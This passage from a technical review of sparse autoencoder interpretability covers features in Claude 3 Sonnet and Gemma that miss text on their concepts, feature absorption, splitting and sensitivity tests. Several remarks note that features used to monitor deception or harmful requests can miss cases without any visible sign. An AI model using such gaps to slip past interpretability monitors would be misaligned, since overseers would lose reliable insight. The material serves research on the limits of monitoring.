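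The name also reached the public without these qualifications. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, which announced a version of the model with the bridge feature turned up, describes a combination of neurons that activates when Claude encounters a mention or a picture of the bridge. Read literally, this is a claim about sensitivity. It means that the feature fires when the bridge is present, but leaves open what else the feature fires on. Most readers would probably take it to mean that the feature fires only on the bridge, which the ratings contradict.

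### Neuroscience that the brain feature misses

The ratings could not test the literal claim either, because they included no text on which the feature was inactive. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure, because it is difficult to generate text about a concept without bias and a feature may stand for something narrower than its description. As a basic check, they ran the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge through Claude in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. The bridge feature fired strongly every time, and no other feature had a higher average activation. This is good evidence that the feature is not tied to English spelling, but the sentence is a very clear example of text about the bridge, so the check does not show whether the feature also fires on less direct references.

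In July 2024, Nicholas Turner, who had also done the original ratings, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson described a broader test in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. They had Claude filter existing text for the concept instead of generating new text, so it only had to recognize neuroscience, not reproduce all the ways people write about it. Anthropic asks readers to treat such notes like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

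For each snippet, Claude first wrote out its reasoning and then rated the concept's relevance from 0 to 10. Its instructions were to consider how often the text mentions or alludes to the concept and how central the concept is to the text's meaning. Different versions of Claude ranked snippets similarly and seldom differed by more than 2 points, though Claude 3 Haiku tended toward all-or-nothing ratings. This initial comparison used snippets on which the feature was active. Humans spot-checked Claude's ratings of snippets on which the feature was inactive, which matter most here.

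Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for each of the four concepts. The three researchers treated a rating of 9 or 10 as a clear instance of the concept, and they counted a feature as detecting the concept if its value was above zero on any token in the snippet. Even by this generous standard, the highlighted features missed most of the snippets in which the concept was present, including many that Claude rated as highly relevant.

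| Concept | A snippet that the highlighted feature missed | Claude's rating | Feature that fired on the most top-rated snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain sciences | Molecules that may stop axons from growing through a scar | 10 | Experimental methods in studies of human subjects |
| Transit infrastructure | City ring roads and machines for boring tunnels | 9 | No clear interpretation |
| Popular tourist attractions | Narration about the history of Angkor Wat | 9 | The history of tourist attractions |

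These three misses probably come from the feature or its description, not from the test. Axons are the long fibers of nerve cells, so a passage on their growth in the central nervous system is clearly about neuroscience.

There is some reason to think the descriptions are imprecise. Templeton and colleagues' strong examples for the brain feature are mostly conversational. One person enjoys books on neuroscience, another asks whether to study it to learn about cognition, and a third recommends a book on consciousness. The passage on axons is technical biology, so "people discussing books and courses about the mind" might be a more precise description. The tourist feature's strong examples are also full of people talking about visits to the Louvre or the Alamo, whereas the narration about Angkor Wat deals with a king's vision and an invasion in 1177. A narrower description works less well for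 the transit feature, whose strong examples include several tunnels. It's hard to think of a reasonable description that covers an underwater rail tunnel but not a question about how to dig one.

Raising the threshold for firing could only add to the misses, because Turner, Jermyn and Batson counted even the weakest activation as a detection.

### More sensitive features

The three researchers next counted how many of the top-rated snippets each feature in the dictionary fired on. The highlighted features ranked in the top 0.1% to 10%, but a feature can rank that high and still fail to fire on most text about its topic. In a dictionary of a million features, the top 0.1% contains 1,000 features. A high rank also doesn't require firing on many snippets, because the average feature in the smallest SAE fires on less than 0.03% of tokens and would be active in fewer than 4% of snippets if its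 activations were scattered at random.

The top features were often poor substitutes. For brain sciences, the top feature responded to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, which may not concern the brain. For transit, nobody could work out what the top feature responded to. A feature can have high sensitivity just because it fires on a lot of text, so the count should be paired with a check on specificity.

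The exception was a feature for the history of tourist attractions, which fired on every snippet with a rating of 9 or more. When the researchers lowered the relevance threshold, it missed some. They had also picked it from a whole dictionary because it had the highest count on these same snippets, so its perfect score may be partly luck, and a fresh sample would be a fairer test. If the feature fires on every passage that is clearly about tourist attractions, either all those passages deal with history or "the history of" makes the description too narrow.

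The bridge was left out of the test because the 160,000 snippets contained too few passages about it. This problem will affect many features in large dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues found that an SAE has about an even chance of including a concept when the concept's frequency is slightly below one divided by the number of live features (those that fire at least once on a large sample of text). The largest SAE had about 12 million live features, so a concept that occurs about once in 12 million tokens has roughly an even chance of getting its own feature. Such a concept would occur about twice in the snippets, which total about 20 million tokens. To find 100 occurrences, Claude would have to rate more than nine million snippets, or 1.2 billion tokens.

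Testing the bridge feature could take much less work. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* had suggested a month earlier that Anthropic search a corpus for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plot the feature's activation on it. This would miss indirect references, but if the feature often failed to activate on the bridge's own name, its description would be hard to defend. The same test wouldn't work for the brain science feature, because no single phrase identifies neuroscience.

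### Several features for one topic

Turner, Jermyn and Batson think that several features may share a topic, much as several features shared Arabic script in the one-layer model. When they looked at tokens that a highlighted feature had missed, they could often find another relevant feature there. One such feature fired very close to the word "brain", in contexts where the brain science feature often did not fire. These other features were still somewhat related to the original concept, particularly in the larger SAE.

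Anthropic's researchers also took the 50 features that fired on the most snippets and charted which of them were active in each top-rated snippet. The snippets fell into groups with different active features. Text that Claude rates as being about a single concept can therefore activate several different sets of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which makes one feature's sensitivity a poor guide to how well the whole SAE captures the topic. They conclude that people should be careful when naming features, because a feature may be "subtly related to a concept rather than fully representing that concept."

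A group of features is harder to describe than a single one, because each description has to distinguish its feature from the others. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results with public SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1. They could extract features and steer with them, but had difficulty telling apart features with similar themes. They point out that nothing in an SAE's training limits how similar two features may be, so each can make sense by itself without a clear boundary between them. The label "brain sciences" could be accurate for both features and still not help a reader distinguish them.

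Sharing does not explain everything either. If the SAE captured the model's activity faithfully, some combination of understandable features should cover every clear instance of a concept. Turner, Jermyn and Batson could not find combinations that fully did this. They write that, in the worst case, the SAE may be missing some of the information Claude 3 Sonnet contains about important topics.

They call the missing part "dark matter", a term that Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, explains in a separate note in the same collection. Olah starts from 13 million features, which included some for San Francisco neighborhoods. Claude can also give information about small coffee shops and street intersections there, and each neighborhood has at least a hundred of these. Extending this to other subjects suggests at least a hundred times as many features, most of them very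 rare. But this argument is about rare concepts, and neuroscience is a common one. The argument could explain why the feature is inactive on text about axons only if Claude represents such text mainly through much finer concepts, such as particular proteins, that the SAE was too small to learn.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. A missing feature does not prove that the SAE has lost the information, because several broader features can together identify a place. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The count also depends on the descriptions. To look for a concept's feature, the researchers took the five features that fired most strongly on its name, had Claude describe each one, and asked a person whether any description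 singled out the concept. A borough would have counted as missing if the description of its feature was too vague.

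## First-letter features that skip some words

In the tests on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model had to decide which snippets were about neuroscience. Tests of spelling don't require a model's judgment, because a word's first letter can be checked directly. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features that seem to mean "starts with S" or "starts with D", and found that they don't activate on some words that start with those letters, for reasons the spelling doesn't explain.

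### The feature that ignores "short"

Chanin and colleagues worked mainly with Google's Gemma 2 2B and a public collection of SAEs for it, each with about 16,000 or 65,000 features. They prompted the model with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter it had to give. They then trained linear probes on the activation vectors at the new word's token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a single direction to separate, for example, words starting with S from all others. For each letter, they picked the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. There were usually one or two obvious candidates.

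No SAE's letter features performed as well as the probe. In SAEs with few active features per token, the letter features rarely fired on words that began with a different letter, but they missed many words that began with the right one. In SAEs with many active features per token, they missed fewer words but fired more often on words that began with a different letter.

One of the letter features, in layer 3, looks like a good detector of words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. In a sample prompt full of S words, it fired on all of them except "short". A different feature, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, fired there instead. The direction of this "short" feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the S feature's, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly. It therefore adds about as much "starts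 with S" to the model's activity as the S feature does.

Chanin and colleagues checked that the model uses the first-letter information in the "short" feature. When they set this feature to zero, the model's raw score for the letter S fell by more than 6 relative to the average of the other letters. No other feature had an effect close to 0.5. They then removed only the probe's direction from the "short" feature and repeated the experiment, and the large effect disappeared. So Gemma represents the fact that "short" starts with S, but the SAE stores it in the "short" feature. They call this "feature absorption".

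To measure how common it is, they used the following procedure for each letter:

1. Find the feature, or the small group of features, that best detects the letter.
2. Collect the words on which all of these are silent but the probe is right, and sample 200 if there are more.
3. For each word, estimate how much the model's answer would suffer if each active feature were zero.
4. Count the word as absorbed if one feature's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and that feature's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's.

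The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe gets right. It was above zero in every SAE tested, including hundreds for Gemma and some trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher rates. Rates varied a lot by letter and showed no clear pattern by layer.

These rates are probably too low. The procedure does not count words for which several features share the letter information, or words on which the letter feature still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, because by then the model has copied the letter information to the end of the prompt, so changing features at the word has little effect. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, adapts the measure to cover all layers and include partial and shared absorption. Rates from the two versions are not directly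 comparable.

### Why training produces the hole

Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $q$ the direction for whatever else is particular to the word "short". Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. Other S words produce $p$ plus parts of their own, which we ignore here, and "short" produces $p+q$. Since "short" always starts with S, $q$ never occurs without $p$.

An SAE with two features available for this could point one along $p$ and the other along $q$. On "short", both fire with a value of 1, for a total activation of 2. It could instead keep the feature for $p$ and point the other along $(p+q)/\sqrt{2}$, which also has length 1. Then only this combined feature needs to fire on "short", with a value of $\sqrt{2}$.

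| Features in the SAE | Cost on other S words | Cost on "short" | Active features on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $q$ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $p$ and $(p+q)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

Both versions reconstruct every input perfectly. If training penalizes total activation, the second has a lower loss. In an SAE that allows only $k$ active features, the second uses one fewer, so another feature can be active and reduce the error somewhere else.

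The encoder can easily produce this pattern. If the S feature reads its input along $p-q$, its value is 1 on $p$ and $1-1=0$ on $p+q$. If the combined feature reads along $\sqrt{2}\,q$, its value is 0 on $p$ and $\sqrt{2}$ on $p+q$. The S feature's decoder direction is still exactly $p$, so skipping some words changes when the feature fires but not what it adds when it fires.

Training can also reach full absorption gradually. If the word feature takes over a fraction $\delta$ of $p$, the sparsity penalty on "short" is $(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This falls steadily as $\delta$ grows, from 2 with no absorption to 1.62 at one half and 1.41 at full absorption. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, prove the same for inputs of any strength. Chanin and colleagues' proof doesn't limit the length of the word feature's decoder direction, so their penalty falls from 2 to 1.

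In a simulation with four known features, Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE's version of the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. Even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the SAE's version of the general feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. When they instead let the strength of the general feature vary, the SAE's version fired at 0.22 in the typical case and was silent when the true strength dropped to 0.75.

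This partial absorption matters for predicting activation values because it makes a feature fire weakly on text that fits its description. The Arabic feature's weak activations, by contrast, fell mostly on text that was not Arabic.

### A description with a list of exceptions

The description "starts with S" overpredicts when the S feature fires. Nearly everything that activates the feature may start with S, but "short" and any other absorbed words fit the description without activating the feature, which lowers the description's precision. An accurate description would have to list these exceptions, which depend on the other features the SAE happened to learn, not on English or Gemma.

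*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature fires on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue, and "female words" describes it well. In an SAE with 1,000 features for the same model, the corresponding feature does not fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which have their own features.

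An explainer that sees only activating passages is unlikely to discover the words a feature skips, and so is a scorer that uses random counterexamples. This seems consistent with Karvonen and colleagues' finding that description scores generally rise with dictionary width while absorption gets worse. The evidence is not conclusive, because they scored features of all kinds, only a few of which would be letter features.

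I would attribute the skipped words mainly to a flaw in the feature rather than in its description. "Starts with S" correctly describes the direction that the feature adds to the model's activity, which may be all that someone steering the model needs. Chanin and colleagues tested this kind of steering by trying to change the first letter that Gemma reported for a word. They zeroed the feature for the true letter and turned on the feature for another. With the best SAEs this worked well on average, but it worked completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would explain some of the failures, since zeroing a feature that is already inactive does nothing.

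Skipped cases are a more serious problem when features are used for monitoring. Chanin and colleagues worry that a feature for bias or deceptive behavior could seem to track the whole concept but miss some cases without any visible sign.

### Feature splitting

Absorption is easy to confuse with feature splitting, the process that replaced one base64 feature with three in a larger SAE. In one SAE for Gemma, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for "l" and "L". The description "starts with L" would be too broad for either feature, but adding "lowercase" or "uppercase" fixes it, and the two features together still cover the letter.

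They detect splitting by training a probe on the best SAE feature, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they treat it as part of a split. For L, the second feature added about 0.08 and later ones less than 0.01 each. Step 1 above allows a group of features because a word that activates the lowercase feature but not the uppercase one should not count as a miss.

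Chanin and colleagues don't consider splitting much of a problem for interpretation, but Bussmann and colleagues are more concerned. If a "punctuation mark" feature splits into features for commas, periods and question marks, the SAE may have no feature left for the general concept, even if that is the one the language model uses. They also cite Leask and colleagues, who found that when an SAE doubles in size, only about a third of the larger SAE's features represent new concepts. The others mostly represent the smaller SAE's concepts more sparsely.

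### Autoencoders trained to avoid absorption

Making an SAE less sparse reduces absorption, but it also makes first-letter features fire on more words that start with other letters. Bussmann and colleagues changed the training instead. Their Matryoshka SAE has 65,536 features and learns to reconstruct the input five times, using only the first 2,048 features, then the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all of them. The training loss adds up the errors of the five reconstructions.

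In the example above, suppose the S feature is among the first 2,048 and the "short" feature comes later. The smallest group has to approximate $p+q$ without the "short" feature. If the S feature fires, the squared error is 1, and if it stays silent, the error is 2. The hole now has a price. (This protection presumably fails when both features enter in the same group, since then the smaller groups contain neither.)

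On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active features per token on average, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a comparable SAE without nesting. The Matryoshka SAE also needed only one feature per letter on average, while the other needed three. Its drawbacks were modest. It explained 70% of the variance in the model's activity instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Description scores were about the same for both designs, despite the tenfold difference in absorption.

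Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs, using over 200 SAEs. Absorption got worse in every design as the number of features rose from about 4,000 to 65,000, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Results that depend on labeled concepts, including spelling, looked quite different on the much smaller Pythia-160M, possibly because that model represents such concepts less well.

Jin and colleagues tried to avoid the loss in reconstruction with a penalty computed over a batch of texts. For each feature, it squares the activation values, adds them up over the batch and takes the square root. If 90 texts produce $p$ and 10 produce $p+q$, the usual penalty is 110 with separate features and 104 with full absorption, so it favors absorption. The new penalty is $\sqrt{100}+\sqrt{10}=13.2$ with separate features and $\sqrt{90}+\sqrt{20}=14.0$ with absorption, so it favors separate features.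 They apply it only to features with similar directions, because otherwise it would also push unrelated features to merge.

On Gemma 2 2B, an SAE with the new penalty had less absorption and splitting than the same SAE without it, and less than one with a rival method that forces feature directions apart. The penalty did not make reconstruction less accurate. The Matryoshka SAE still had the least absorption, but it was the only design that lost some reconstruction accuracy. The penalty also reduced absorption on two models with 8 billion parameters. Its theoretical guarantee depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs that Jin and colleagues checked. When they applied the penalty to all pairs of features, absorption fell sharply, but reconstruction became considerably worse.

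It is less certain whether Matryoshka features are better in general. Bussmann and colleagues reported large gains on two tests of how well an SAE separates concepts, but Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found both tests unreliable. At some settings, scores on these tests got worse the longer an SAE trained. The audit did not cover the absorption measure, which is meant to diagnose a specific fault rather than serve as a general score. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) offers independent support for Matryoshka SAEs, which recovered the true features best on artificial data with known features, despite poor reconstruction. They did less well when very few features could be active, apparently because many features never fired.

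### Beyond spelling

The argument about $p$ and $q$ applies whenever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Chanin and colleagues suggest it partly explains the low sensitivity that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. This explanation fits the feature that fired very close to the word "brain", often where the brain science feature did not fire, but nobody has tested it by intervening on the model.

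There is little direct evidence of features skipping words outside spelling. The skipped names in the children's stories are one example, found by inspection in a very small model. The measured rates all come from first-letter features, where researchers know the right answer for every word in the vocabulary. Measuring a similar rate for a "mammal" or "neuroscience" feature would require a reliable list of the cases in which it should fire.

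Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, do study families of meanings, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear, but they use "absorption" for nearly the opposite outcome, in which the specific concepts lose their own features and share one for the family. Suppose $k$ members of a family are present at once, and each consists of the shared direction plus a remainder of length $\alpha$ of its own. If every active feature costs $\lambda$, separate features cost $\lambda k$. The family feature alone costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is cheaper when

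$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

In SAEs for Pythia-160M, Zhang and colleagues found that the geometry of the feature directions followed the predicted ordering across families they had not used to develop their measure, with correlations of −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. This suggests that sparsity also distorts hierarchies of meaning. But they compared the features' directions, not when the features fire, so the result doesn't show that a "fruit" feature fails to fire on mentions of apples.

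Absorption is probably not the only reason features miss their concepts, since Tian and colleagues found that feature sensitivity falls as dictionaries get wider, even in Matryoshka SAEs.

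## Clear-looking features that ignore similar texts

Unlike first-letter features, most features have no known list of the cases in which they should fire. In 2025, Tian and colleagues devised a test that requires neither such a list nor a description of the feature, and ran it on thousands of features.

### Imitating the examples

Tian and colleagues avoid descriptions because an SAE feature and its description can both be wrong. A neuron is part of the language model, so if it doesn't activate on text that fits its description, the description is wrong. An SAE feature is only a learned approximation of something in the model, so the same failure could also mean that training produced a poor feature. The team therefore has a language model imitate the activating passages directly. They liken this to having a perfect description, one that is no broader than the real passages and precise enough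 to produce text indistinguishable from them.

The test has four steps:

1. Search 2 million tokens of text for passages that activate the feature. Keep 15, of which 10 are the strongest and 5 come from a random draw that favors high values. Cut each one down to the activating token and the ten tokens on either side.
2. Show the 15 passages to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini with the activating tokens marked. Ask for new texts that keep whatever the examples have in common and vary only in the ways they vary.
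3. Run 10 new texts through the language model and its SAE.
4. Calculate the share of the 10 on which the feature fires. This is its sensitivity.

One feature fired on the word "resource" in passages about programming, including a question about resource folders in Java. GPT-4.1-mini's response included a question about the resource directory of a Python application.

A feature is tested only if it activates on at least 15 passages in the 2 million tokens and still activates on at least 90% of its passages after they are shortened. Many features fail the second condition. Without it, a feature might fail to activate on a short new text only because it needs more context.

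### How many clear features do badly

The main analysis used an SAE with 1 million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, from Google's public Gemma Scope collection. Of 10,000 features sampled at random, 2,061 passed the filters. Tian and colleagues also scored each feature's interpretability using a detection test from SAEBench. A score of at least 0.9 would normally suggest a clear feature, and 1,347 features reached it.

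| Sensitivity | Features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 1,265 | 93.9% |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.5 | 59 | 4.4% |
| 0.2 or below | 23 | 1.7% |

Tian and colleagues write that "many" interpretable features have poor sensitivity. About 94% of the clear-looking features fired on more than half of the new texts, so "many" does not mean "most". But the other 6% is still a lot for someone who wants to rely on one particular feature, such as a detector of harmful requests. The interpretability score is a poor predictor of sensitivity, with a correlation of only 0.24. The counterexamples in the interpretability test are mostly random, so they rarely include text on which the feature should have fired.

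Sensitivity was even more weakly correlated with two other common measurements, how often a feature fires (−0.06) and how closely its direction resembles that of its nearest neighbor in the dictionary (0.06).

The count of 82 features at or below 0.5 is approximate, since each score is based on ten texts. If the texts were independent, a feature that fires on 70% of them would have a 15% chance of scoring 0.5 or less and about a one in 600 chance of scoring 0.2 or less, so chance can hardly explain the 23 lowest scores. The cutoff at 0.9 is uncertain too. In other models, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that individual features' scores on a similar test shift considerably with a new sample of passages, so another sample would probably have put somewhat different features in the table.

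Tian and colleagues also looked at the opposite case, features with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores. Most of these features seemed understandable, and the researchers attributed the low scores to noise in the automatic scoring.

Eight of the clear-looking features had a sensitivity of zero. For three of them, the test may have caused this result, because the new texts began with the target words, which were supposed to activate the feature. In about 30% of all the new texts, five or fewer tokens came before the target words. Most of these texts still activated their feature, but they failed to do so more often than texts with more tokens before the target words.

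### Are the new texts really similar?

If GPT-4.1-mini had misidentified what the examples had in common, a low score would reflect that error. To check this, human annotators judged 102 texts, each shown next to several passages that activated a feature with an interpretability score of at least 0.9. They didn't know whether each text was a new text that had not activated the feature, a real passage that had, or a text written for a different feature.

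| Text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New text that failed to activate the feature | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples, one text "unrelated" |
| Real activating passage | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Text written for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The annotators found the texts that failed almost as similar to the examples as real activating passages were. This is good evidence against gross misunderstandings by GPT-4.1-mini. But the samples are small, and the difference between 79% and 83% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the new texts could be noticeably worse than the real ones or no worse at all. At least one author was among the annotators, though this matters less because the annotators did not know the source of each text.

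Annotators can only judge the properties they notice, and a larger sample would not fix this. One of the base64 features in Anthropic's one-layer model responds more strongly when the string decodes to readable text. If a feature fired only on such strings, a language model asked for similar ones might well produce random characters, which an annotator could not tell apart from the examples. The feature would not fire on them, so it would get a low score even though it was following a rule that nobody had noticed.

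Features tied to what the model is about to write pose a similar difficulty, because passages that look alike can need different next words. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne list the failure to recognize such features among the main faults of automatic descriptions.

A low sensitivity score shows that the obvious reading of a feature's examples is too broad, but the feature may still have a coherent meaning. Whether it is erratic or follows a hidden rule matters for understanding the language model. It matters less to someone who uses the feature as a monitor based on the obvious reading, because the monitor will miss texts they expect it to catch in either case.

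The opposite risk is that GPT-4.1-mini copied its examples, which would have made the test too easy. Tian and colleagues looked for shared runs of tokens that ended at the activating token. Runs of five or more were slightly less common between a new text and an example (3.1% of pairs) than between two examples (3.7%). Runs of two or more were slightly more common (20.8% against 18.0%). GPT-4.1-mini therefore sometimes reused short phrases, but its texts shared longer ones with the examples no more often than the examples shared them with each other.

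The scoring is also generous in counting any activation above zero as a success. A feature that fired at a hundredth of its usual strength on all ten texts would have a perfect sensitivity of 1. Any higher threshold would lower the scores or leave them unchanged. Tian and colleagues list as a limitation that the scores don't reflect activation strength.

### Wider dictionaries, lower sensitivity

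Tian and colleagues then compared 29 SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection, all trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with 1 million. The average share of similar texts that a feature missed was therefore roughly twice as high in the larger SAEs, at 13–15% compared with 6–8%. Among SAEs with the same number of features, those with more active features per token had higher sensitivity.

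All the Gemma Scope SAEs use the JumpReLU design, in which each feature has its own learned threshold. Tian and colleagues tested smaller SAEs from SAEBench, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features, to see whether the effect of width depended on this design. These SAEs cover seven designs and two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Average sensitivity fell as width increased in every design, including Matryoshka SAEs.

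The size of this second decline is hard to determine. An appendix table gives average sensitivities after filtering of 0.984 for the narrowest Gemma SAEs and about 0.98 for the widest, a drop of well under one percentage point. But in the same table, ordinary ReLU SAEs score higher than most other designs on Gemma, whereas the main text ranks them last, so the column may instead show how often the shortened passages still activate their features.

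The filters complicate the comparison too. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, requiring features to fire on their shortened passages excluded 51% of features at the smallest width and 79% at the largest. At the largest width, the average of 0.85 to 0.87 describes only about a fifth of the features sampled, those that respond to a few nearby words. A feature that tracks the subject of a long discussion would probably be excluded. The filters also exclude features too rare to supply 15 passages, although finding rare concepts is a main reason for training a large SAE.

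Tian and colleagues repeated the analysis with other cutoffs and reweighted the features so that every SAE had the same mix of common and rare ones. Sensitivity still fell as the SAEs got wider, so the filters alone are unlikely to have created the trend. But we can't tell from these results how the excluded features behave on longer texts.

Part of the trend might come from the test. Wide dictionaries have more feature splitting, and 15 short passages may not show what distinguishes a narrow feature from the similar features produced by the split. GPT-4.1-mini would then write some texts that activate one of those features instead. A blinded human check at each width would help only if the annotators could see the distinction. Recording which other features fire on the texts that fail to activate the intended one would be a more direct check.

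### A different answer from paraphrases

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion about width. They studied TopK SAEs, which allow only $k$ active features. They define sensitivity as the probability that a feature active on a text is still active on a GPT-4o paraphrase of it. They trained SAEs for the small model GPT-2 with every combination of three widths and three values of $k$, and focused on rare features, those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs.

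| What varied | Settings | Average sensitivity of rare features |
|---|---|---|
| Active features, $k$ | 32 / 64 / 128 | 0.645 / 0.591 / 0.497 |
| Dictionary width | 3,072 / 6,144 / 12,288 | 0.575 / 0.589 / 0.570 |

Width made almost no difference to sensitivity here. Allowing more active features lowered it, whereas in Gemma Scope, more active features went along with higher sensitivity. The two sets of numbers are not directly comparable, because Huang and colleagues averaged the activation vectors of up to 64 tokens into one before testing for the feature, while Tian and colleagues tested whether it fired on individual tokens. The widest SAE for GPT-2 was also much narrower than the narrowest in Gemma Scope. When Huang and colleagues trained larger SAEs on Gemma 2 9B with $k$ fixed at 64, the sensitivity of rare features fell slightly with width, from 0.672 at about 16,000 features to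 0.647 at about 65,000.

In a TopK SAE, a feature can drop out even if its own score hardly changes, because other features' scores rise above it. Huang and colleagues grouped active features by how far their scores were above the cutoff for the top $k$. After paraphrasing, 94% of features in the group closest to the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% in the group farthest from it. A JumpReLU feature, by contrast, only has to exceed its own threshold, so other features' scores don't affect whether it is active.

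They then added a training penalty for features that fall behind competing features on a paraphrase. On texts not used to choose the method, the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with little loss in reconstruction quality. Since the test texts and the language model stayed the same, at least some of the original misses must have come from the SAE. The penalty did not help on Gemma.

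Paraphrases are also a harsher test than imitations, because they change the wording. For example, GPT-4o turned "former secretary of state" into "ex-secretary of state". A feature for the word "former" should not activate on that paraphrase, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some rare features may track such details. GPT-4.1-mini was less likely to remove them, because its instructions were to keep any trait common to all the examples.

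### When the writer also sees a description

In preliminary experiments, Tian and colleagues gave the language model an automatically generated description of the feature along with the examples. The new texts were then less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues don't report the size of the drop. After reading samples, they thought some descriptions were too general and imprecise.

This is informative because the writer could still see 15 real passages. A merely incomplete description should have done little harm alongside them, but an overly broad one can mislead the writer by suggesting that texts well outside the range of the examples would also work.

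*SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a feature that Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, described as responding to instructions for web development. Texts written from this description did not activate the feature at all. Texts written from a new description, which named the programming language Dart and some of its software packages, activated it strongly. The feature responded reliably, but to a much narrower subject than its original label suggested. Another feature on the site was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

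Broad descriptions may also explain why the brain science feature in Claude 3 Sonnet looked so much worse than the average feature in the widest Gemma SAEs, which fires on about 86% of similar texts. Anthropic's researchers looked for everything that fitted a short description, while Tian and colleagues asked only for texts like a feature's strongest examples. Imitating the brain feature's strongest examples would have produced more conversations about the mind, not a passage about axons.

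The language models, the SAEs and the choice of features also differed, so the description may not account for the whole gap. Running the imitation test on the brain feature would show how much the description explains. If the feature fired on nearly all the new conversations, the main problem would be its description.

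## Predicting activation values token by token

The imitation and paraphrase tests treat a feature as either active or inactive. Simulation is more demanding because the scorer has to predict the feature's activation value on every token. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023 to test descriptions of neurons, and SAE researchers soon adopted it.

### GPT-4 and the neurons of GPT-2 XL

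Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller OpenAI model. They followed three steps for each neuron:

1. Run tens of thousands of 64-token passages through GPT-2 XL and pick out those on which the neuron is most active. Show GPT-4 some of them, with the neuron's value next to each token, and ask for a short description.
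2. Give only the description to another instance of GPT-4, the simulator, and have it predict a value from 0 to 10 for every token of some new passages.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true values.

The simulator assigns a probability to each value from 0 to 10, and the prediction is the probability-weighted average of these values. For example, if it assigns 70% to 0 and 30% to 10, the prediction is 3.

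Most neurons are rarely active on random text, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) point out in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. The score therefore came from ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones.

Over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, which means, according to OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, that the descriptions account for most of the neurons' "top-activating behavior" as judged by GPT-4. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. The average in layer 10, for example, was 0.147. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe randomly chosen neurons again, with GPT-3.5 as the simulator. They tried five ways of presenting the passages, and each gave an average score of about 0.12.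 Neurons that OpenAI had scored above 0.35 averaged about 0.23 in the new test. The weaker simulator probably explains part of that drop, and some of those neurons had probably scored above 0.35 by luck.

One experiment suggests that much of the difficulty came from the neurons themselves. Bills and colleagues started with random directions in layer 10, each a weighted combination of neurons. They had GPT-4 describe each direction, adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched the simulated ones, and repeated the process. The resulting directions averaged a score of 0.718. The explainer and simulator were the same as before, so the gain came from having something easier to describe. But the procedure optimizes the same score used to evaluate the directions, and the directions may not play an important role in GPT-2 XL's computation.

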